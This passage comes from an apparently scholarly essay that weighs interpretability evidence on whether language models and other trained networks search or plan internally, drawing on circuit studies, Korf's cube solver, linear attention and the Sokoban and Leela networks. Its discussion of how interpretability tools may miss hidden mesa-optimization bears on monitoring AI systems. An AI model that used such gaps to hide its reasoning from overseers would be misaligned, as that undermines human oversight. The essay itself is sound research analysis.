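Indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks outside recall, requires slightly more than looking up a fact. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2 XL. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one of them, Mary and John have gone to the store and the last words are "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues say they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits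 an interpretable algorithm", which is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, using random single-token names. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared before, others turn attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. This is a choice between two candidates only in a loose sense, because particular heads implement the rule for eliminating one of them, and nothing in the circuit represents an objective that the model could apply to other options. Even a model with a capable planner would not need the planner to finish this sentence, so r is again close to zero.

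How Wang and colleagues tested components also affects s. To remove a head's contribution, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. As they point out, this deletes the information that varies between sentences and preserves whatever is constant, so, like causal tracing, it could miss a component that represented a standing objective. They also concentrated on attention and left the MLP layers intact.

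Researchers still use this task because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it again, with GPT-2 small, because it has "the right shape", meaning that each answer is one token and therefore easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Other standard tasks are similar. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which is about how to evaluate interpretability research, includes seven circuit studies for replication. They cover identifying indirect objects, completing acronyms, judging whether one year is later than another, predicting the names of function arguments in Python documentation, resolving pronouns, checking whether brackets balance, and finding the largest number in a list. Only the acronym task is described as involving several consecutive output tokens.

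A current benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits on a slightly wider range of tasks. It includes indirect object identification and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits because researchers had already studied them extensively. It also includes two kinds of multiple-choice question because hardly anyone had studied them, and methods tuned to the same few tasks might not work elsewhere. One kind states the answer in the question ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The other consists of school science questions, which are the most likely of the four tasks to prompt search because they give the model four candidate answers, though a model might simply recall the answer and match it to a letter.

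The benchmark's main language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues say that analysing a model on a task is generally meaningful only if the model does the task well, so they focus on combinations of model and task with at least 75 per cent accuracy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that was based on the benchmark and used the same threshold. The threshold is sensible for studying how models succeed, but it tends to exclude tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where search would presumably be most useful.

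The benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness, which is roughly how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains when researchers disrupt everything outside the circuit. A high score shows that they have found the components that matter, but not whether those components retrieve an answer or compare several, which is what the sceptic needs to know. A study of this kind can therefore add to the number of tasks examined without showing that any of the mechanisms it finds is not search.

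Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability", that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts to explain arbitrary circuits have gone less well. They also note that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task while poorly approximating what the model does on any one prompt. If the model searched on only a few hard prompts, the search might not show up in the average.

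Better tools have not yet removed these limits. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that most current circuit methods explain why a model produced one specific token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, where a plan would matter most, remains difficult to analyse. They add that an analysis may identify a real mechanism but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. This matters for s because researchers could rule out search on a prompt if they had a complete account of how the network handled it, but with a partial account, search might still be running alongside the lookup they found.

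### Prompts that researchers could not explain

A study of a more capable model gives some idea of how incomplete these accounts are. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers made of 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they graphed how the active features influenced one another and the output, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

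"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper describes its published examples as success cases, and says that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It also calls the examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limitations of the tools used.

The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated a similar bias with a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net. If the mesh is too wide to hold small fish, catching only large ones is no evidence that the sea has no small ones, because the net would miss them anyway. Interpretability tools may have the same kind of bias. If they work best on simple mechanisms, published explanations will mostly describe simple mechanisms, whatever else the model does.

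To see how large the effect could be, suppose that a model uses search on 10 per cent of prompts, and that the tools yield an explanation for 5 per cent of those prompts and 27 per cent of the rest. The overall success rate is then about a quarter, similar to Anthropic's, but only 2 per cent of the explained prompts involve search. A collection of 20 published explanations would have a two-in-three chance of containing no examples of search.

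Nobody knows whether the real bias is close to this large. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, which is one reason to expect some bias. If the model compared options in deciding where to attend, the graph could miss the comparison. But the same method found features for candidate rhyme words, so it can detect at least some of what search would involve. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the other poems or their features had missed the planned words. The missing features could therefore reflect either r or s.

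The quarter figure covers mechanisms of every kind, and researchers may be better or worse at recognising search than other mechanisms, so it isn't an estimate of s. But Lindsey and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from it about safety. They write that if their present methods found no problems in a model, this would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

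### Tasks chosen to reveal planning

Selection also favours findings of planning, because researchers who are looking for planning choose tasks on which they expect to find it. Rhyming couplets are a common choice because the last word of a line constrains the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses 1,200 couplets that another language model wrote for the purpose, and *What's the plan?* (2026) uses rhymes and question answering.

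In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) constructed sentences in which a later word determines an earlier one. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should choose "an" over "a" if it is going to say "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. They favoured tasks that had probably appeared in training, because models tend to perform better on those.

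The most thorough selection comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess program Leela, which has 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. To find positions that would be hard to judge at a glance, they started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve, and kept only those that Leela solved correctly. This left 22,500, or 2.5 per cent. They explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

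Their filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, up from 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the first player has sacrificed a piece there. Their results are weaker on puzzles without this pattern, so extending the findings to chess positions in general would be risky.

I think selecting which cases to study weakens the evidence against planning more than the evidence for it. One convincing example is enough to show that a network can look ahead, so it makes sense for researchers to search where that is most likely to occur. They would need a sample that represents everything the network does to show that it never looks ahead. Selection does mean that these studies can't be used to estimate how common planning is. The 2.5 per cent, for instance, is the share of puzzles that passed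 the filter, and Leela may look ahead on many of the others.

For the same reason, a failure to find planning is stronger evidence against planning when the task favours it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on the couplet in which Anthropic had found planning. Gemma produced a good rhyme, but they found no sign that it had planned the rhyme. This result is stronger evidence against planning in Gemma than a great many examples of it recalling facts by lookup.

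Nainani and colleagues also come closest to an unselected sample. They took the first 60 exercises that Gemma solved correctly from a set of basic Python problems. They counted the model as planning if it had a feature for a token it would write later, and if suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later token from the output. They labeled 13 exercises as planning, 11 as improvising, and 36 as neither.

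If the labels are correct, Gemma planned on at least 22 per cent of these exercises. The method classified only 40 per cent of them. But the labels are debatable. On an exercise about tetrahedral numbers, the method traced the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the network's first layer, which could just be an effect of the instructions on the answer. Latent planning also doesn't require comparing alternatives, so 22 per cent isn't an estimate of r for search. The figure does suggest that the choice of tasks matters a great deal, because the same test on fact recall would presumably have found almost no planning.

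### A rough estimate

We can estimate r in the formula from the studies above. Apart from the tasks that researchers chose in order to find planning, these studies cover 11 kinds of task: factual recall, the seven replication tasks, arithmetic, and the two kinds of multiple-choice question. Only the school science questions give a model much reason to compare candidates. If a model that sometimes searches has an even chance of searching on those questions and almost no chance on the other ten kinds of task, r is about 0.05.

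A quarter is a reasonable guess for s, given Anthropic's experience. Twenty independent studies that found no search would reduce the probability of search from 30 per cent to 25. If researchers always recognised search (s = 1), the same studies would reduce it to 13 per cent. Better tools would therefore strengthen the sceptic's argument considerably, but even perfect tools could not settle the question on tasks like these.

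This estimate applies at most to models like those researchers have studied. Most of the circuits above come from models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, and Mueller and colleagues say that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. In their tests, GPT-2 small got about 92 per cent of indirect objects right, but no more than 10 per cent of anything else. Some studies also find more latent planning in larger models. The absence of search in GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence about a much larger model that has also been trained to carry out long tasks.

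Some philosophers consider more than probabilities when judging a failure to find something. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer observes that scientists who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as informative even when they had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. By the same reasoning, "language models do not search" could be a useful working assumption, because testing it requires researchers to find out which tasks call for search and whether their tools would detect it. That is a good reason to do the experiments, but it doesn't justify much more confidence in the assumption before anyone has done them. Researchers could start with systems known to search and see how much of their machinery looks like lookup.

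## Designed systems in which lookup does part of the searching

A program can consist almost entirely of lookup tables and still search. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) describes one that keeps 82 megabytes of tables and examines hundreds of billions of positions to solve a typical cube. Lookup and optimization are even closer in linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, because a single formula describes both.

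### A Rubik's Cube solver built on tables

A Rubik's Cube has 20 movable pieces, 8 corners and 12 edges, and turning its faces can produce about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. General strategies for solving it typically take 50 to 100 moves. Korf wanted the shortest possible solution, counting any turn of one face as a single move. If redundant moves are left out, such as turning the same face twice in a row, each position leads to about 13.3 others on average. That gives about 2.5 × 10²⁰ sequences of 18 moves, far too many to try.

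Korf's program uses the algorithm iterative-deepening A\* (IDA\*). It looks for a solution up to some maximum length and, if there is none, raises the limit and starts again. Within each round it follows one sequence of moves at a time. At every position it adds the number of moves made so far to an estimate of the number still needed. If the total exceeds the limit, the program abandons that sequence and all its continuations, then backs up to try another. As long as the estimate is never too high, the program can't discard a solution within the limit, so the first solution it finds is as short as possible. Starting again each time adds only about 8 per cent to the work, because each round is about 13 times as large as the one before.

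The search time depends on the quality of the estimate. A simple estimate, based on how far each edge piece is from its proper place, averages 5.5 moves. Korf calculated that with this estimate, his workstation would take over 250 years to solve a cube at depth 18. He therefore used three tables known as pattern databases, an idea that Joseph Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer had applied to the Fifteen Puzzle. One table gives the exact number of moves needed to solve the corner pieces alone, for each of their 88,179,840 arrangements. The other two do the same for two groups of six edge pieces, with 42,577,920 entries each. Computing all three took about an hour. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving part of it, so no entry is too high. The program uses the largest of the three numbers as its estimate, which averages about 8.9 moves.

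For each position it generates, the program converts the arrangement of the pieces into an index and reads the number stored there. This is a lookup-shaped mechanism in the strictest sense. The program handled about 700,000 positions a second. Korf estimated that it would have handled only 100 a second if the tables had been kept on a disk, where each read would take ten milliseconds.

Korf tested the program on ten cubes, each scrambled with 100 random moves. The shortest solution was 16 moves for one cube, 17 for three and 18 for the other six. The search covered 3.7 billion positions for the easiest cube and just over a trillion for the hardest. A complete search to depth 17 covered about 122 billion positions and took about two days. As far as Korf could determine, nobody had found optimal solutions to random cubes before.

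Suppose a researcher who didn't know how this program worked studied it with the methods used to study factual recall. They would find that tables take up nearly all of its memory, because a search that follows one sequence at a time needs to store little besides that sequence. They would also find that editing an entry could change the answer, since a stored number that was too high might make the program discard the shortest solution and return a longer one. The researcher could correctly conclude that the program relies on lookup and that its tables affect its output, but not that it doesn't search.

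The program's lookups are a sign of search because almost all of them are for positions on sequences of moves that it later abandons. Another program could use the same corner table just to report how many moves the corners in a given position need, and it would read the table once, for that position. Someone who examined only the table could not tell which program was using it.

The tables also contain information about the goal. Each entry is a distance to the solved cube, and a different target pattern would require new tables. So a component that only does lookup may still store values that depend on an objective the rest of the system pursues.

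### Trading memory for search

Korf also estimated how much searching a table saves. Let n be the number of possible positions, m the number of table entries, and b the average number of new positions that each position leads to. Since d moves can reach at most about bᵈ positions, a typical solution has a length of about log_b n. By the same reasoning, a typical table entry is about log_b m. An estimate of e moves spares the program roughly the last e levels of the search, so the number of positions it has to examine is

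t ≈ b^(d − e) ≈ b^(log_b n − log_b m) = n/m

For Korf's tables, n/m is about 250 billion. The ten cubes took 353 billion positions on average, 1.4 times as many. The figures agree partly by luck, because the approximations err in opposite directions. The corner entries average 8.8 moves, compared with about seven by the formula. But an estimate of about nine moves saves less searching than the formula implies, because the program abandons positions with high estimates and spends most of its time on those with low ones. Korf calls the analysis informal and presents the relation as a hypothesis.

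If it holds, search and lookup are two ends of a scale:

| Table entries | Positions to examine (n/m) | Time at 700,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2 million years |
| 173 million (Korf's tables) | 250 billion | 4 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 43,000 | 0.06 seconds |
| 4.3 × 10¹⁹ (every position) | 1 | almost none |

A complete table would take up about 22 million terabytes at Korf's half a byte per entry. A program with this table could solve any cube by repeatedly choosing a move that reduces the stored distance by one. It would have to compare up to 18 moves at each step, or none if the table stored the best move instead of the distance. All the searching would have happened earlier, when someone built the table. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* suggests that training plays this role for language models.

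The important questions about a lookup are therefore how much of the problem it covers and what calls it. The prompts in experiments on factual recall correspond to the bottom row, where the lookup covers the whole problem and leaves nothing to search for. For other problems, a model's stored answers may cover only part of what it needs.

The scale also supports the sceptic's argument from limited depth. A network with billions of parameters but only about a hundred layers should rely heavily on memory, and nothing like Korf's search could fit inside one forward pass. But better tables also reduce the amount of search needed. Korf estimates that each 13-fold increase in table entries reduces the search depth by about one move. A network with very good stored estimates might need to compare only a few options, and those comparisons would be easy to miss among the lookups.

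### Linear attention as a lookup and as a gradient step

Korf's program keeps its tables separate from its search procedure, so a researcher could at least identify each of them, whereas linear attention has no such division.

In ordinary attention, every earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The layer scores each key by how well it matches the query, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) compares this to a lookup table with continuous values. Linear attention skips the conversion and uses the scores themselves as weights.

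Now suppose that a prompt contains example inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ, and the task is to predict the output for a new input x. A linear model predicts Wx, where W is a matrix. Its squared error on the examples is

L(W) = ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ‖²

Gradient descent changes W in the direction that reduces this error fastest. If W starts at zero, the error on each example is just yᵢ, so one step of size η gives

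W₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and the prediction for the new input is

W₁x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention computes the same thing, up to the factor η, if the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x. It compares x with each stored input and adds up the stored outputs in proportion to the match. Both "retrieval" and "a step of optimization" accurately describe this computation.

With η = 1, keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and values 3 and 5, the query (1, 0) returns exactly 3. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, it overlaps with the first, and the same query returns 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. Further gradient steps would correct this, giving 1.92 after the second step and eventually converging on 3. Each of those steps depends on the errors that remain after the previous ones, so only the first step from zero is equivalent to plain retrieval of the stored values.

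*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) presents a related result that applies to nearly every neural network. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as its initial weights would, plus the result of a lookup over every input it received in training, with the error signals as the stored values. The mathematics dates from the 1960s and holds whatever the network learned to do, so, as with the key-value formula for MLP layers, we can't tell from it what the layers jointly compute.

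### Whether trained transformers take gradient steps

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested whether training produces this solution by training small transformers on random regression problems. In most of the experiments, each prompt contained ten examples of a new linear function, and the network had to predict the output for another input. A network with one linear attention layer learned to make almost exactly the same predictions as one gradient step from zero. The match held even for inputs larger than any in training, where both methods did badly. Ahn et al. (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, later proved that the best possible weights for such a layer make it perform one gradient step, rescaled to suit the data.

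Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer, but for five layers the researchers had to tune ten additional parameters to match it. The match was worse with ordinary attention than with linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their findings are restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems, and that gradient descent may be only one of many ways transformers learn from a prompt.

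In the follow-up *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sequences, which is closer to how language models learn. They again found evidence of gradient-based fitting. They compared this mechanism with an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier items similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Both mechanisms begin with a layer that joins each item to the one before it. The induction head then retrieves the closest matches, while the gradient-based mechanism fits a linear model to all the pairs. A researcher who had found only the first layer could not tell which mechanism the network was using.

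The evidence that real language models learn this way is weak. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text do so. They gave Meta's LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in its prompt, and compared its predictions with those it made after being fine-tuned on the same examples instead. The predictions differed considerably, and the order of the examples affected the prompted model much more than the fine-tuned one.

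Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built solution needs some weight matrices to be over 99.99 per cent zeros, unlike LLaMA's. This objection is less convincing, because the construction only requires certain products of matrices to have the right form, and matrices with few zeros can have such products. They also could not test every part of the model that might be doing the fitting. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

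Another group had reported more direct evidence, finding that examples in a prompt changed the internal states of GPT-style models in ways that resembled the effects of fine-tuning. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which cannot learn from a prompt, and got comparable similarity scores. They also showed that two unrelated sets of random noise could score 0.25 on one of the original measures if the noise was large enough. The scores therefore provide little evidence that the trained models were performing gradient descent.

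Some recent networks have gradient steps built in. *Depth Memory* (2026) lists a 2025 model from the Kimi Team among designs that take one such step per token. But a layer built to optimize may not work by optimizing. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied layers that fit a small internal network to the keys and values as they process the input. They reversed the internal updates, so that every step made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. The language model did about as well as before, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the original.

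Replacing the queries with keys also made little difference, which is hard to explain if the layers were retrieving stored values. Liu and colleagues show that such layers are equivalent to linear attention with learned keys and values, and suggest that they work by mixing features. If so, it is misleading to describe the layers as either optimizers or memories.

### Fitting data and pursuing an end

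Even if a language model took gradient steps on its prompt, it would only be fitting the examples there, not comparing actions or favouring any state of the world. Korf's program is closer to the kind of optimizer that worries people because it compares sequences of actions by the states they lead to, though only on a simulated cube and with a goal that Korf chose.

It is also hard to say which objective linear attention has. *FG²-GDN* (2026) notes that linear attention's update can be seen as gradient descent on a different objective, which rewards the output for pointing in the same direction as the stored value. Unlike squared error, this objective has no minimum, so further steps would make the outputs grow without limit. But the first step from zero is the same for both objectives, so no experiment on a layer that takes only that step could show which one it has. This supports the stricter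 reading of mesa-optimization, under which a network must represent its objective explicitly.

Korf's program and linear attention prove that lookup is compatible with search and with optimization, but they don't show how often training combines them in language models. Korf designed his program by hand, and the clearest results on gradient steps come from small networks trained on artificial problems. Both cases support the assumption, in the earlier example with invented numbers, that a model with search would very probably still recall facts by lookup, but they give no reason to raise the 30 per cent starting probability that the model has search.

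## Trained networks that are known to plan

Some trained networks can show what search looks like when training produces it, because there is separate evidence that they plan. Korf's solver can't show this. Researchers have analyzed the internals of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, a small transformer that finds paths through trees, and the network inside the chess program Leela. In each case, most of the parts resemble lookup. The Sokoban network is also a direct test of the methods, because one study of it found no clear sign of search and a later study found one.

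### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets. The network has about 1.29 million parameters, takes in a picture of the board and outputs the next move. Its three layers run three times per move, and their internal state carries over from one move to the next. It learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The reward was 10 points for solving a level and 1 for placing a box on a target, with small penalties for each move and for taking a box off a target. Nobody gave the network a model of how boxes move or a search procedure.

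The network's behaviour suggests planning: its solve rate rises by 4.7 per cent if it can process the opening position several extra times before it moves. But a network that relied on a large collection of good habits might also benefit from extra processing, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They would count that network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

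Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal state. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the internal state did far better than probes given only the board. In some levels, the decoded plan started with a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. By altering the internal state to represent a different plan, the researchers could get the network to carry out that plan. Plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, in many places at once, which the researchers compare to a parallel bidirectional search.

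### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds these plans. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers inspected every channel and classed 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means the network will later push a box right from that square. Other path channels record the player's own movements or combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times. The remaining 37 channels mostly hold the next move and the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

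To test these labels, the researchers cleared the channels' stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the board, so the channels could not carry a plan forward. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent. In 86.3 per cent of cases, editing the box channels also made the network take a different move that the researchers had chosen.

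### Extending a plan by one square

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels extend a plan by one square. If the plan pushes a box right from one square, the box will arrive on the next square, so the kernel raises the "push right" value there too. A mirror-image kernel extends plans backward from the targets. Other kernels link different directions, which allows a path to turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network favours going straight.

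Consider a single row of the board. Let R(x) be the strength of "push right" at square x, and D(x) the strength of "push down". Leaving out many details of the real network, one round of updating is roughly

R_new(x) = g(a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) − c·D(x) + o(x))

The weights a and b extend plans forward and backward, and c makes the two directions compete. The term o(x) is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The function g keeps the values within bounds.

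Suppose that a box is on square 1 and its target is square 6, so the network has to push right from squares 1 to 5. At first, only squares 1 and 5 are active. After one round, squares 2 and 4 are active too, and after another, square 3 joins the two halves. If there is a wall on square 3, that square's value becomes negative, and the same kernels pass the negative value on to squares 2 and 4, then to 1 and 5. The push from square 1 therefore loses support because of an obstacle two squares away. If the box could also start along a clear route down, "down" will win the competition at square 1.

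Taufeeque and colleagues tested both parts of this account. In one large level, the plan ran into a wall, faded back to an earlier junction and continued along a different route. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall. Across transitions from 512 levels, the same intervention stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

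An extension kernel on its own is a lookup-shaped mechanism. It maps "push right here" to "push right one square further on", using the same fixed weights at every square of every level, and makes no comparisons. A researcher who isolated it would find an association much like the one between the Space Needle and Seattle. The network plans only by repeatedly applying such kernels to their own earlier results while competing directions suppress one another.

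In both Sokoban planning and factual recall, the option with the highest total wins, but only the Sokoban network is searching. Its score for a first push depends on what lies further along the route, so it is comparing routes by their consequences. Factual recall is a lookup because nothing in it checks where an answer leads.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The case is much stronger than for linear attention, because the network works towards a state of the board. It is less clear whether the network represents its objective explicitly. The reward penalised every move, so a faithful copy of it would favour short routes. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. Normally it takes the shorter route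 because that route connects first, so its usual preference for shorter routes comes from how fast plans grow, not from a stored score. Although the network does search, it may be a borderline case on the strict reading of mesa-optimization.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches between boxes. But they found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't unique to one network.

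### Chained retrieval in a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to language models than the Sokoban network, which is not a transformer and learned from reward. Their network was a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters that learned by predicting the next token. Each prompt listed the connections, or edges, of a random tree with 16 nodes, then named a goal and the root. The network had to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

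A node can have two children, only one of which leads to the goal, so the network has to look beyond the next node before writing it. Suppose the edges include 2→7, 7→4 and 4→9, the path so far ends at node 2, and the goal is node 9. The first layer stores each edge's start node at its end node, and copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In the second layer, attention finds the edge that ends at 9 and retrieves 4. The third layer finds the edge that ends at 4 and retrieves 7. The fourth retrieves 2, where the path currently ends, so the next node must be 7. Each step of this procedure, called backward chaining, is a lookup that takes a node and returns its parent.

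To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only retrieves that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. For longer paths, it starts additional chains at positions in the prompt that hold no useful information, such as commas, and joins the fragments where they overlap. Replacing the contents of those positions had a large effect on longer paths but almost none on paths of up to five edges. When chaining isn't enough, the network uses a simple rule that favours child nodes with children of their own.

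Backward chaining in a tree looks ahead without comparing alternatives. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. According to *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), chaining edges is enough to get from the goal to the root, but getting from the root to the goal requires finding that path first and then reversing it. Backward chaining partly supports the sceptic, because it shows that a network can solve what looks like a search problem by retrieving one item after another.

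That shortcut isn't always available. As *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) explains, directed graphs can contain branches, loops and dead ends, so a depth-first search has to keep track of visited nodes and determine when to backtrack. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a transformer that learned a different solution. The vector for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and successive layers merge these sets, so the network can follow all the branches at once without backtracking. Picking the branch whose set contains the goal means comparing candidates against a criterion, so chained retrieval can amount to search.

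Merging also weakens the argument that a forward pass is too short for a sizable search. If each layer doubled the distance covered, six layers could reach nodes 64 edges away, compared with at most six if each layer retrieved one edge. But the transformers found the task harder to learn as the graphs grew. Making the models larger didn't help, and they still struggled when they could write out intermediate steps.

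### Look-ahead in Leela

When Leela plays chess, a separate program uses its network to guide a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without this search. It chooses a move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The study counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a puzzle is Leela's follow-up to the opponent's reply.

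Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to each position that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, then copied Leela's internal state at one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the layer 10 state at the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. A probe could also read the third move's landing square from the network's state with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy.

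One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in over a tenth of puzzles. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, so each resembles a table of where a piece could go. Stopping these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square had an effect at least that large in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. These table-like heads therefore help the network work out the consequences of a move that has not been played yet.

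This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues note that they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) examined that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. Cruz also extended the analysis to the seventh move, for which the probe's accuracy was low but better than chance.

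Both lines therefore influence the choice, as we would expect if the network compared them. But separate pattern detectors could also produce this result if each added support for one line, much as attention heads add support for an answer in factual recall. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. The layer 12 head's importance also varies with the kind of position, and is greatest when the opponent recaptures on the square where the first move landed and when checkmate is near.

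In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a newer Leela network with tools also used on language models, replacing both its MLP layers and its attention with sets of features. The listed features include detectors for an opponent's knight, for squares a bishop could reach and for threats of checkmate. Some represent how good a position is, but none on the list compares moves. Tracing the features behind different candidate moves showed that the network processes these moves largely in parallel, which is compatible with either search or independent scoring. Someone who had only the list of features could easily conclude that the network works by recognising patterns.

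### When habits override look-ahead

Even working look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the original Leela network would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move appeared in a middle layer, but the network finally chose a different one. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and those moves still influenced its output. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move remained the network's choice until the final MLP layer overrode it.

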